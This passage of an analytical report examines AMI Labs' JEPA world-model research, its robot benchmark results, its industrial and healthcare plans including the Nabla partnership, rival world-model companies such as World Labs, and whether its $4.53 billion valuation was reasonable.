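The numbers differ, but both models rank the pairs in the same order, so they are well aligned. With thousands of items, a common method is to compare each item's nearest neighbours. If four of the ten captions closest to the cup's caption belong to photographs that are also among the ten closest to the cup's photograph, the score for the cup is 40%. The alignment score is the average over all items.

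A high score shows that a model groups things, such as cups with mugs, much as a vision model does, but the model may still be unable to answer a question, write a program or plan a movement.

An LLM may score lower because it keeps more information. "A dog runs" and "a dog ran" could describe the same photograph, but an LLM has to distinguish them because the tense affects which words are likely to come next. That distinction is irrelevant to a vision model. The result also depends on which of the LLM's layers the researchers examine, since its last layers are specialised for predicting the next word.

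The result does support a narrower claim, that a network can learn visual similarities from text without being very large. The reason may be LeCun's training method or the small model's data. The finding is also evidence against another of his arguments. If a model trained only on text develops representations like those of a vision model, then text contains more information about the visible world than his comparison with a four-year-old suggests.

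### From simulation to real robots and industry

Most of the evidence for JEPA world models comes from simulation, where newer models are usually compared with LeWorldModel and its relatives. Two groups have tested LeWorldModel's encoder on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. Li and colleagues attached a network that outputs actions to the encoder and trained both on demonstrations. The combination succeeded 71.2% of the time. Their improved encoder raised the success rate to 81.2%, or 86.4% with extra tuning on the weaker tasks. Yan and colleagues got 77.7% with LeWorldModel's encoder and 85.3% with their own.

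OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built on an LLM, scores 97.0% on the same tasks. It has seven billion weights, several hundred times as many as LeWorldModel, and was pretrained on a large collection of robot recordings, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two methods. The scores do show that success rate alone is not a reason to choose a small JEPA over a language-based model, although the JEPA would be much cheaper to run.

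Only two of these studies used real robots, and they support different claims. Yan and colleagues used a robot with two arms and three cameras to put objects on bread or a plate and to pour water. They collected 100 demonstrations of each task and ran 50 trials. The robot succeeded 79.3% of the time on average with their encoder and 60.0% with LeWorldModel's, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But it had learned to imitate the demonstrations and did not plan with a world model. The experiment shows that a JEPA's representations can help a real robot if training preserves the right information.

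V-JEPA 2 is the only model in these studies that controlled a real robot by predicting the results of possible actions and comparing them, which is what LeCun wants AMI Labs' systems to do. The robot moved single objects around a table, and people supplied the intermediate goals.

None of these studies took place in a factory, warehouse or hospital, and AMI Labs still had no product in June, according to Tech Times. The laboratory results are far from what a workplace would need. V-JEPA 2's arm takes 16 seconds of computing per action, so it could try to pick up and place about 12 cups an hour. At its 80% success rate, it would fail with two or three of them.

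## The plan to sell world models to industry

AMI Labs plans to earn its money from businesses rather than the public. When the company announced its funding, LeCun said in WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* that the strongest uses of world models would come from selling them to other companies. The AMI Labs website lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as target markets.

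### From one partner to many industries

The plan starts with a few large companies that own machines. In March LeCun told Knees and Holtermann that AMI Labs would share "selected research advances" with these companies. They would presumably supply recordings from their equipment and somewhere to test the results. Sacra expects that in a typical project AMI Labs will collect the customer's sensor data, adapt its model to the customer's machines, simulate the results of possible actions and then pick a safe one.

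LeCun told WIRED that the company would work first with partners such as Toyota and Samsung, and learn from them how to apply the technology more widely. It eventually wants to build a "universal world model" that could help a company in any industry, a goal he called "very ambitious".

A universal model would spread the cost of research over many customers. If, for example, the basic model cost $300 million to develop and $5 million to adapt for each customer, the total would be $105 million per customer with three customers and $15 million with 30. But if each adaptation cost $50 million, the total would still be $60 million per customer with 30 customers, and AMI Labs would look more like an engineering consultancy than a software company.

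V-JEPA 2 is the best evidence that a world model can be adapted with little new data, since it needed very little robot data after its training on internet video. However, the robot data and the internet video both came from cameras and showed people or machines handling objects. Pressure and vibration readings from an engine have little in common with internet video, so a model for engines might have to learn almost everything from the manufacturer's own data.

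### The aircraft engine

LeCun gave WIRED the example of a realistic world model of an aircraft engine, which would help the manufacturer make the engine more efficient, cut its emissions or keep it reliable. He gave no details, so the figures below are invented to show how this might work.

Sensors on a jet engine record shaft speeds, fuel flow, temperatures, pressures and vibration, and inspectors photograph the blades with small cameras. Dirt builds up on the compressor blades, which makes the engine burn more fuel, and ground crews can wash it off. A world model would turn the latest readings into a representation of the engine's condition, then predict the engine's next six months with and without a wash.

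Suppose an engine burns $2 million of fuel in six months and a wash costs $10,000, including the time on the ground. The dirt returns steadily over the six months, so the average saving is half the initial saving.

| Where the engine flies | Fuel saving just after the wash | Average saving | Money saved | Worth washing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean routes | 0.5% | 0.25% | $5,000 | No |
| Dusty routes | 1.5% | 0.75% | $15,000 | Yes |

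A fixed maintenance schedule would treat the two engines the same. But the predictions have to be accurate, because an error of slightly more than half a percentage point in the initial saving would reverse either decision.

Engine makers already use software for this kind of work. A physics simulator calculates temperatures and thrust from equations and the engine's design. Engineers can use it for conditions in which no engine has flown, but it includes only the effects they thought to put in. Monitoring software compares an engine's readings with those of a healthy one and raises an alarm when they diverge. Some firms combine the two in a "digital twin", a simulator that they keep adjusting to match one engine. Engineers could also use a good one to answer the question about washing.

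AMI Labs' model would differ mainly by learning the engine's behaviour from recordings instead of equations, so it might pick up the effect of something nobody had put in the simulator, such as unusually sticky dust at one airport.

But maintenance records can mislead a model that learns from them. Airlines tend to wash their dirtiest engines. If those engines burn 2% too much fuel before a wash and 1% too much afterwards, they still burn more than clean engines that nobody washed. A model that simply compared washed engines with unwashed ones would wrongly predict that washing increases fuel use. To avoid this, its representation has to include how dirty each engine was beforehand. The records also contain few failures to learn from, because airlines replace worn parts before they break.

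The engine is also an odd choice for demonstrating a JEPA, because most engine gauges produce a modest set of numbers that an ordinary model can predict directly. A JEPA would have a clearer advantage with inspection photographs or raw vibration signals.

### Factories, robots and wearable devices

In refineries and chemical plants, AMI Labs would compete with control software that has worked for decades. It probably has a better chance where the important information is visual. On a car-painting line, for example, a camera might show fresh paint starting to sag, and a world model could predict whether slowing the line or cooling the booth would save the finish. A wrong prediction would mean repainting the car, so a painting line would be a much safer place to start than a chemical reactor.

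At an event in Seoul in October, LeCun said Korea could play an important part in developing these models because of its manufacturing strength and AI talent, Nam reported. Korean factories would be useful to him both as customers and as sources of data.

LeCun also said on the same visit that future robots would have to predict what comes next, as people do, so that they could manage actions nobody had trained them for, according to 박. Today, developers often teach a robot each task by demonstration. If a task takes 100 demonstrations of three minutes each, a factory with 200 tasks needs 1,000 hours of them, and more whenever the product changes. A robot that could plan from a picture of the finished job would spare manufacturers most of that work. V-JEPA 2 has planned this way with single objects on a table, but far too slowly for a production line.

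Wearable devices would only give advice, and the wearer can ignore bad advice, so mistakes matter less than they do in a robot. Smart glasses that had watched someone cook, for example, could warn that the pan was about to boil over. But glasses have tiny batteries, so the model must either be very small or run on a phone or in a data centre, which means sending out video of everything the wearer looks at.

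### Healthcare and Nabla

AMI Labs' first announced partner was Nabla, LeBrun's previous company, whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. LeBrun called healthcare "my baby" in Forbes' *Why Yann LeCun’s Hot New AI Startup Is Targeting Healthcare* (2026). Nabla's customers include more than 150 health systems and provider groups, so it could save AMI Labs years of building its own relationships with hospitals.

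Nabla (2025) announced an "exclusive strategic partnership" with AMI Labs on 18 December, the day LeCun named LeBrun as the lab's chief executive. Nabla would get first access to AMI Labs' models. LeBrun would stop running Nabla but remain its chairman and chief AI scientist. According to TechCrunch, Nabla's board supported his move in exchange for "privileged access" to the technology.

In March, Nabla's chief operating officer, Delphine Groll, told the health news site STAT that Nabla and AMI Labs were working closely together but had no formal equity or licensing agreement yet (Aguilar, 2026, *Health tech startup tied to $1 billion AI funding deal*). Neither company appears to have published what the partnership's exclusivity covers or how long it lasts.

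Nabla's *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (Groll, Raison and Lebrun, 2026) argues that world models will bring "safe, deterministic, auditable decision-making" to medicine and a credible route to regulatory approval. A deterministic system always gives the same answer to the same input, even if that answer is wrong. Developers can make an LLM close to deterministic by having it always choose the highest-scoring token, while the planner in LeWorldModel, a world model, draws its candidate plans at random. So determinism doesn't distinguish world models from LLMs.

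The claim about auditing is more plausible. A doctor could inspect the treatment a planner proposed and the result it predicted before treating the patient. But the doctor would also want to know why the model predicted that result, and a list of unlabelled numbers wouldn't explain it. Medical records have the same flaw as the engine records, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients. Regulators will want evidence from trials whichever kind of model a company uses.

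Sacra expects Europe's AI Act to help AMI Labs by requiring companies to document how high-risk systems behave, starting in August 2027 for AI built into products. The European Union has since postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026.

Much of Nabla's planned work also has little to do with the physical world. Groll and colleagues write about coordinating care teams, patient records and scheduling systems, which largely involves working with text. LeCun's argument for world models is much stronger for heart monitors and medical scans. Nabla expects to combine world models with LLMs rather than replace LLMs.

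### The conflict of interest

As head of AMI Labs, LeBrun may have to decide how much to charge Nabla, a health company he chairs. Suppose he owned 2% of AMI Labs and 10% of Nabla (both figures are invented). If AMI Labs charged Nabla $10 million less than another health company would pay, his share of AMI Labs' loss would be $200,000, while his share of Nabla's gain would be $1 million.

Besides the price, AMI Labs has to decide how many researchers to assign to Nabla's problems and whether to turn away Nabla's competitors, some of which may have more patients and better data.

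LeCun is a founding investor in Nabla too. Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, two of AMI Labs' lead investors, have also invested in Nabla, so they have less reason to raise objections they might otherwise make on AMI Labs' behalf. Investors that own shares only in AMI Labs have the most to lose from a deal that is generous to Nabla. The usual remedy is for directors with no stake in Nabla to approve any contract while LeBrun and LeCun stay out of the decision. AMI Labs doesn't appear to have said whether it does this.

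LeBrun stopped being chief executive of both companies in the summer, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it if he remains Nabla's chairman, as the December plan intended. There is still a reasonable case for the partnership, because a young research company needs a first customer that will tolerate unfinished technology, and Nabla's managers already know LeBrun.

### Toyota, Samsung and Meta

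Nabla was the only partner AMI Labs had publicly agreed to work with when it raised the money. In March LeCun told Knees and Holtermann that it was too early to give details about customers, and that industrial partnerships would start in the coming months. But he named Toyota and Samsung to WIRED as companies AMI Labs would work with first.

LeCun was more tentative about Meta, his former employer. He said he was talking to the company about working together, and that AMI Labs' models could power the assistant in its smart glasses. He said that when he told Zuckerberg he was leaving, Zuckerberg replied, "OK, we can work together." Meta needs AMI Labs less than a carmaker does, because it owns V-JEPA 2 and could develop it further itself.

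| Company | Status of the work with AMI Labs |
|---|---|
| Nabla | Partnership announced in December 2025; no licence or equity agreement as of March 2026 |
| Toyota and Samsung | Named by LeCun in March 2026 as first partners; no contract made public |
| Meta | In talks as of March 2026 |
| G42 and Analog | Memoranda of understanding signed in October 2026 |

The memoranda with the two Abu Dhabi companies are the clearest sign of progress since the round, but they are not orders. No paying customer for a world model is publicly known.

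### When there might be a product

Published timelines for AMI Labs range from "quickly" to a decade, largely because they refer to different milestones. WIRED reported in March that the company would release its first models quickly, though LeCun didn't expect most people to notice. Sacra wrote the same month that AMI Labs was still doing fundamental research and wasn't trying to earn revenue soon. It added that the company's managers accepted that proving the technology commercially could take several years. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun had said before leaving Meta that such systems might take about ten years to mature.

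These forecasts can all be true, because a laboratory can publish a model within months, test it with a manufacturer for years and only then sell it widely.

Some reports also mention five years. The clearest source for that figure is LeCun's lecture at Brown University in April 2026, where he said five years was the soonest researchers might be confident of their path to human-level intelligence. That was his best case for the science, and it doesn't predict when AMI Labs will have products. The company could sell a useful engine model long before then, or it could reach his research goal without having a product that factories would buy.

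By September, AMI Labs had stopped discussing dates. At the All In conference, Rabbat declined to describe what the company was preparing. He then said by email that it was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't talking publicly about products, according to TechCrunch's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The French site Begeek's *World Models* adds that he wouldn't give a timetable either.

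Suppliers to the industry don't know much more. Alex de Vigan runs Physicl, which provides data to world-model companies. He told the conference's reporters that he could make more useful data if he knew what his customers were working on.

Both articles explain the silence as a defence against competitors, which might rush into any market that AMI Labs chose. That is possible, but the company has listed its target industries on its website since January, so competitors can already see its general direction. It may instead not have decided which industry to pursue. The money it has raised makes it easier to wait, though investors will want to see a choice before they fund another round. World Labs, the other company the articles discuss, instead agreed in late September to join the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, 2026).

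Forlini interviewed LeCun for *Fortune* in October, and the article opened with LeCun's attacks on people who warn of AI disasters rather than with anything AMI Labs had to sell. LeCun called such warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

As of early December 2026, nine months after the promise of quick releases, AMI Labs does not appear to have gone beyond small research models or released a commercial product.

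### Charging for open models

LeCun wants AMI Labs' technology to be open source because he thinks AI is too powerful for any one private company to control. Sacra expects the company to sell access to a model running on AMI Labs' computers, as well as a version, possibly open source, that customers could install on their own. The installed version would suit hospitals and factories that can't send their data elsewhere.

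A company can give a model away and charge for helping customers use it. A manufacturer that downloaded a free world model would have to connect its sensors, train the model on its own machines, add safety limits and check the results. Many would rather pay the developer to do this. This business, often called open core, works best when customers lack the skills to do the work themselves. AMI Labs' most prominent partners, Toyota and Samsung, have plenty of engineers, so they may be among the customers with the least reason to pay for help.

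Openness also reduces what AMI Labs can offer Nabla. If everyone can eventually download a model, "first access" gives Nabla only a head start, perhaps of a few months. AMI Labs could publish its general models and keep the medical versions exclusive to Nabla, but then the most useful models would be closed to other health companies.

### Who would keep the profits

Even if the technology works, most of the savings could go to the companies that own the machines. Suppose a world model saves an engine maker $100 million a year, but the maker's own engineers could save $90 million with a digital twin. AMI Labs can't charge more than the $10 million difference. The engine maker can also refuse to share its data, and AMI Labs can't build a model of the engine without it.

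Sacra warns that AMI Labs could supply the core intelligence while capturing "only a fraction of the economics". Sacra also sees a threat from companies that build the robot, collect the data and train the model themselves, because a factory might prefer to buy one complete system.

AMI Labs would have more bargaining power if its model improved with every customer, since no single manufacturer could match a model trained on data from all of them. Its contracts would have to let it use each customer's data to improve the model for the others, and Toyota is unlikely to want its factory data to improve a model that Hyundai can buy.

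LeCun has promoted a partial answer in Tapestry, a separate plan for an open AI model that many countries could train together. As The Next Web explains, each participant trains a copy on its own data and computers, then sends only the model's weights to a central server, which averages them. If one factory's training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and another's moves it to 0.48, the shared model gets 0.51, and neither factory's recordings leave the building.

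The same method could protect industrial data, but it wouldn't stop competitors from benefiting, because the shared model would still have learned from Toyota's factories. AMI Labs could promise to leave Toyota's weights out of the average, but then its universal model would learn nothing from Toyota.

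## Rival world models and the forecast that every company would claim one

When AMI Labs announced its funding, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told TechCrunch that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model" to raise money. That six-month period ended on 10 September 2026.

LeCun doesn't appear to have made a similar forecast that month. His predictions in March concerned AMI Labs' own technology, such as the universal world model it hopes to build one day. He came closer in June, when he said on a podcast that the term "is quickly becoming a buzzword", as ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reported, but by then the trend had already started.

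### Four kinds of system

Companies and laboratories call at least four kinds of system "world models." The example of a robot arm about to push a cup near the edge of a kitchen table can show how they differ.

A JEPA uses the camera image and the proposed push to predict a representation of the kitchen a moment later. A planner can compare this representation with a goal, though people can't view it as an image.

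Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces interactive video from a text description. A user can describe a kitchen, for example, and then move through it while the model draws each new frame in response. According to VentureBeat, it runs at 24 frames a second, or about 42 milliseconds per frame. Jiang (2026) writes in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* that users can explore a scene for several minutes and make it rain.

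World Labs' Marble turns a description, photograph or video of the kitchen into a three-dimensional scene made as a Gaussian splat, a cloud of millions of tiny coloured particles. A designer can load the scene into a game engine and view it from any angle. But a basic splat doesn't record which particles belong to the cup or how heavy it is, so somebody has to add the objects and physics before the cup will fall when pushed. Gradient Flow's *The World Model Minefield* describes current scenes as "vignettes" with hard boundaries, and says developers are working towards scenes whose objects have stable identities and physics.

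Developers use Nvidia's Cosmos mainly to make training data. For example, it could generate thousands of videos of cups falling in different kitchens and under different lights for a robot to learn from. VentureBeat puts Cosmos and Genie 3 in the same technical category because both generate the scene and its physics together. They differ mostly in how customers use the video.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses it |
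|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Images or sensor readings, and a proposed action | A predicted representation | Mostly researchers |
| Interactive video (Genie 3) | A prompt, then the user's actions | Video that responds to the user | People trying Google's research preview; Waymo |
| 3D scenes (Marble, Atlas) | Text, images or video | A scene, or views of it from chosen angles | Designers, film and game makers, robot developers |
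| Training simulators (Cosmos) | Text, images or video | Artificial training video | Developers of robots and driverless cars |

The categories overlap. Waymo, for example, adapted Genie 3, an interactive video model, into a simulator for training its driverless cars. Such a simulator can show a child running into the road without putting a real child in danger.

Several smaller companies also make interactive video. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, describes Decart, a Tel Aviv company whose system generates video fast enough to show shoppers how clothes would move on them. Odyssey, in Palo Alto, has a model that needs one Nvidia H200 chip per user, and each chip can cost up to $40,000. If renting the chip cost $2.50 an hour, someone using the model two hours a day would cost Odyssey $150 a month in computing alone. That may be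 acceptable for training surgeons, but it is far more than most people pay for video games.

The JEPA models tested so far fall short of VentureBeat's description of JEPA as the efficient alternative, suited to robots and driverless cars because it responds quickly and copes with background noise. AD-E2E-JEPA was far too slow for a moving car at its most accurate, and camera noise badly disrupted LeWorldModel.

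### Realistic video and correct predictions

LeCun argues that a system can make convincing videos without understanding how things move and affect one another. According to IBM, he told *MIT Technology Review* that a generative model built to predict every detail of the future will fail because the world is unpredictable.

A video generator asked to show a robot pushing a closed box might make one clip in which the box slides 30 centimetres and another in which it slides 10, and both would look real. If the robot has just lifted the box and found it heavy, only the shorter slide is likely. A film-maker could use either clip, but a robot that planned its push from the wrong one would leave the box in the wrong place.

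LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs, defines the term more broadly. In an essay that ABC News quotes, she wrote that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured and how objects respond to force.

Her newest model, Atlas, fits her definition better than his. Its users mostly control the camera, so they can see the kitchen from behind the table but can't change anything in it by moving the camera. Jiang makes roughly the same distinction as LeCun, calling Marble a generator of 3D video and Genie 3 a video-game simulator. On this view, a true world model is part of an agent and predicts the results of the agent's decisions before it acts.

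A generative model can do that job too. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned from recordings of people playing the video game *Minecraft*. It then practised inside its own predictions, trying actions and keeping those that worked. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, including gathering materials and making tools, in a landscape that is different in every game. Much of its skill came from this practice, but Jiang's claim that it needed no demonstrations seems too strong, since its training data showed people playing.

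Danijar Hafner, who led the project, told Jiang's source that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. He and LeCun therefore agree that an agent shouldn't have to generate every frame to plan ahead. But unlike LeCun, Hafner wants training to produce a representation that retains enough detail to reconstruct the image, and he doubts that a model should compress reality as much as a JEPA does.

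The experiments give each of them some support. LeWorldModel's encoder lost most of the information about a gripper's rotation, the kind of loss that worries Hafner, but V-JEPA 2 planned a robot's movements much faster than Cosmos. Randall Balestriero, LeCun's collaborator, admits that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information a JEPA keeps is useful. *Minecraft* is also an inconclusive test, because the game has simple rules and there are plenty of recordings of people playing it.

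LeCun's objection also matters less to many people who use generative models. A designer wants a picture, and a JEPA doesn't make one. The objection is more serious when a company trains robots on generated video. If the cups in the videos slide too easily, the robot will learn to push too gently. Developers can catch such errors by testing the robot on real cups, but that uses up some of the time and money the simulator was supposed to save.

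### World Labs joins AMD

World Labs was AMI Labs' best-known start-up competitor. Fei-Fei Li founded it in San Francisco in early 2024 with Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall. Her laboratory had earlier created ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the neural network that made the 2012 breakthrough.

World Labs had raised about $230 million by the start of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). On 18 February, three weeks before AMI Labs announced its round, World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion. Investors in the World Labs round included Sea, the fund manager Fidelity, and the chip companies AMD and Nvidia. Nvidia and Sea also invested in AMI Labs, so they have backed two different ideas of what a world model is.

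Autodesk, which makes design software for engineers and architects, invested $200 million in World Labs and became an adviser to it. World Labs did not disclose its valuation, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). By late July, World Labs had also acquired SceniX, which Li discussed in an interview about using simulation to train robots.

World Labs introduced Atlas on 1 September. The model accepts text, images, video and 3D data, and gives each image a position in space. The user chooses a path for the camera, and Atlas produces up to a minute of high-resolution video along it. It can also output the scene in 3D.

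A demonstration in World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) shows the model mixing reconstruction with invention. Given one photograph of a garden, Atlas drew an aerial view in which the garden was accurate but everything else was made up. A second photograph let it draw the neighbouring cottage correctly, and a third did the same for the main house. World Labs says Atlas usually needs only two or three images for a faithful result and can use more than a hundred. An invented doorway might please a game designer, but it could ruin a robot's training if the developer wanted an exact copy of a warehouse.

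Atlas is an "autoregressive diffusion transformer". LeCun rejects autoregressive generation, but AMI Labs' chief science officer, Saining Xie, helped invent the diffusion transformer. World Labs expects Atlas to keep improving with more computing power, much as developers of language models expect of theirs. At launch, people had to request early access, and the company planned to build later versions of Marble on the model.

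On 28 September, World Labs agreed to sell itself to AMD in an all-share deal worth about $8.2 billion. It was AMD's second-largest acquisition, according to *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (Lilly, 2026). Li became AMD's chief scientist, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Johnson and Mildenhall stayed on to lead the World Labs team with her.

AMD, whose main competitor is Nvidia, designs chips for training and running AI models. A new chip takes years to develop, so it helps to know early what kinds of calculation future models will need. Su gave this reason for the purchase (Dina (2026), in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*). AMD and World Labs had worked together since 2025 to make World Labs' models run well on AMD's chips, and Su had been an early investor. Li argued that without "a focused hardware effort" AI would remain inefficient and, for her purposes, "trapped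 in the digital world" (Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*).

AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed its acquisition of World Labs, but its filing with the American securities regulator gives the date as 13 November, according to Kwon (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*. AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners. If those shares make up the whole $8.2 billion price, each was worth about $547. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) gives the same total price, which investors may now use as a benchmark for AMI Labs.

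World Labs is no longer an independent competitor to AMI Labs, but it now has the backing of AMD, a large chip company. World Labs promised "widely accessible open models" as part of the deal. AMD can afford to give models away because, like Nvidia, it earns its money from hardware. AMI Labs has no chips to sell, so free models from either company would make it harder for AMI Labs to charge for its own.

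The two companies may also compete for partners in Korea. Su met the head of Samsung's chip business there in October, along with 13 Korean AI chip and software companies. Kwon reports industry speculation that she wanted to discuss AI for robots and machines, though AMD has announced no specific plans. AMI Labs also hopes to work with Samsung.

### How far the label spread

LeBrun's forecast was wrong if taken literally. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-funded AI start-ups, were still building large language models in late September, which Oreskovic presents as a different approach from world models. Ineffable Intelligence beat AMI Labs' seed-round record without the world-model label, promising "superhuman intelligence" instead.

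LeBrun was exaggerating, but the weaker claim that the term would become fashionable has held up better. In July, Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) described a "plethora" of new announcements about world models over the past year. In September, World Labs introduced Atlas as a world model, and Emulate was trying to raise its seed round. PsiBot, a Chinese company valued at $1.48 billion, was also in the field by then.

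These examples don't show that companies were relabeling themselves to attract money. Emulate's founders had worked on world models at DeepMind before they needed investors. World Labs had been in the field for two years when LeBrun spoke, and Overworld, a small Rhode Island company that generates video-game worlds, started in 2025. The trend had already begun, so LeBrun deserves only partial credit for predicting it.

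Investors and journalists also apply the label. Niantic Spatial, which grew out of the company behind *Pokémon Go*, has more than 30 billion images and 3D scans, largely from players of the game. It calls its systems "large geospatial models", but Goldman includes it among the start-ups building world models. The venture firm Kindred Ventures has invested in several companies that Fortune (2026) describes as focused on world models, including Causal Labs, which predicts the weather. A weather model predicts how a situation will change, but it doesn't fit LeCun's definition because it doesn't predict the effects of actions a forecaster could take.

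Testing the forecast properly would mean finding what share of the AI start-ups that raised money between September and December 2026 called their product a world model, and comparing it with the share the year before. It would also mean checking whether the companies had changed their technology or only their descriptions. Nobody appears to have published such a count. The known cases suggest that the term became popular among companies working on video, robots and 3D scenes, but there is little sign that it spread to AI companies in general.

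The label has become hard to interpret even within those fields. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that "world model" has become a stand-in for whatever current AI lacks, and she worries that the industry will use it to cover every gap between today's systems and human-level AI. Jiang reports that Mitchell thinks compact models that can simulate the world would be a real improvement. But researchers haven't agreed on what such a model should represent, or shown that representing physical reality would produce general intelligence.

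One of those gaps is metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it does and doesn't know. A robot might predict that a cup will stay upright without estimating how uncertain that prediction is. A world model's design determines whether it helps with this, so a buyer can't tell from the label "world model" alone.

Before world models became fashionable, researchers already disagreed about them. Quanta Magazine noted in September 2025 that they couldn't agree on what a world model should represent, how accurately, or how to detect one inside a network. The idea dates to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions.

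Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Jiang's source that people switch between many world models depending on the task, rather than relying on one. If machines need to do the same, AMI Labs may have to build separate models for engines, kitchens and hospitals instead of the universal one LeCun hopes for.

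## Was the valuation reasonable?

In March 2026, investors valued AMI Labs at $4.53 billion, including the money they put in, when it had about a dozen employees and nothing to sell. Other AI labs at a similar stage were getting similar valuations. It is much harder to say whether the price was good, because that depends on the chance that the company becomes enormously valuable, which nobody can measure.

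Most people who have publicly praised the deal own part of the company. Nick Patience, an analyst at Futurum, is an exception. He holds no shares in the companies he discussed, although Futurum does research and advisory work for technology companies, including some of those he discussed. In *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, published on 13 March, Patience (2026) argued that investors were paying "primarily for scientific credibility and long-term option value". An option here means a small chance of a very large gain, where the buyer can lose only the stake. He called this reasonable, but warned that the company would come under pressure when the next round required evidence of progress.

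### Paying for people

Settle and Deveney of the lead investor Greycroft wrote on 10 March that they believed in AMI Labs' thesis but that their conviction came from its team. Patience also called the founders' combined expertise "genuinely unusual" for such a young, small company.

The timing suggests that reputation mattered more than results. In December 2025, before the company had launched, Fortune reported funding talks at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. In January, TechCrunch wrote that investors were keen on this kind of research "product or no product".

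Good AI researchers are scarce, and large companies pay a lot for them. Meta hired Alexandr Wang as part of a deal in which it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI. If JEPA failed, another company might still buy AMI Labs for its staff, which limits how much the investors are likely to lose.

But researchers can leave. About a third of the team at Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, has left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. The departures don't seem to have hurt the company's valuation, since the same article reports that it is preparing to raise money at $40 billion. But unlike AMI Labs, it already had a model to show investors by then.

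AMI Labs also has only part of LeCun's time. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*, he joined the investment firm 224 Ventures in August alongside Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models. The firm has more than $100 million and invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in young AI companies.

### A large market, some years away

Greycroft also argued that much of the real world "does not behave like language", so factories and robots need a different kind of AI. Other investors also expect this market to be large. In June, Jeff Bezos's start-up Prometheus raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation to build an "artificial general engineer" for industry, according to *Prometheus lève 12 milliards de dollars pour l'IA physique* (Soumillon, 2026).

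That is encouraging about the market but discouraging about AMI Labs' place in it, because Prometheus raised almost 12 times as much money. Bezos's investment office was one of the five lead investors in AMI Labs, but he can profit from industrial AI even if AMI Labs loses.

LeCun hopes to have applications for aircraft engines, cars and robots in three to five years, according to Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup*. Counting from the round, that is between spring 2029 and spring 2031. If AMI Labs' spending rose to $630 million a year in its third year, it would run out of money in spring 2029 and have to raise more before it had much to sell.

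Patience doubted that any of the company's target markets could adopt world models quickly. He added that laboratories raising this much money had usually needed either a rich backer or a clear route to revenue, and gave DeepMind before its sale to Google as an example. In June, Tech Times made a similar complaint about the lack of a product and the long research plan, though its count of about a dozen staff was already out of date.

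Some competitors already have products. World Labs has sold Marble, a 3D scene generator, since 2025. In November it released its newer model, Atlas, to developers, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. These products don't do what AMI Labs wants its models to do, so they haven't taken its customers. But they give World Labs users to learn from, and AMI Labs has very few.

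Patience also questioned the science. He accepted LeCun's criticisms of LLMs but thought it was contested whether world models would solve those problems or just bring "a different set of tradeoffs". The experiments published since then mostly support him. JEPA models plan faster than their rivals, but can lose information that a robot needs and cope badly with camera noise. The investors in March couldn't have known most of this. They had V-JEPA 2's tests on real robot arms, which were promising but small.

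### A hedge against language models

An investor who already owns shares in LLM companies might buy a stake in AMI Labs in case LLMs reach a limit. LeCun, who has a large financial interest in the idea that they will, told WIRED in March that extending LLMs to human-level intelligence was "complete nonsense".

Suppose a fund has $100 million in LLM companies and $2 million in AMI Labs. If LLMs stall and the fund loses half of the $100 million, its $2 million stake has to grow to $52 million to cover the loss. AMI Labs would have to be worth 26 times as much as in March, or about $118 billion, even if it never issued another share.

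The hedge works only if LLMs stall and JEPA succeeds. If both approaches stall, the fund loses money on both. It would probably also lose on both if investors turned against AI in general, because AMI Labs depends on them for its next round.

LLMs have kept improving since March. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that volunteer mathematicians certified the proof within a day. LeCun exempts mathematics from his criticism of LLMs because computers can check the answers, so the proof doesn't show that an LLM could run a factory. But it weakens the case for buying shares in AMI Labs in the expectation that LLMs would soon stop improving.

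### European independence

Pierre-Éric Leibovici runs daphni, a French venture firm that invested in the round. He said AMI Labs could be the first European company to grow as large as Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft, according to VKTR.

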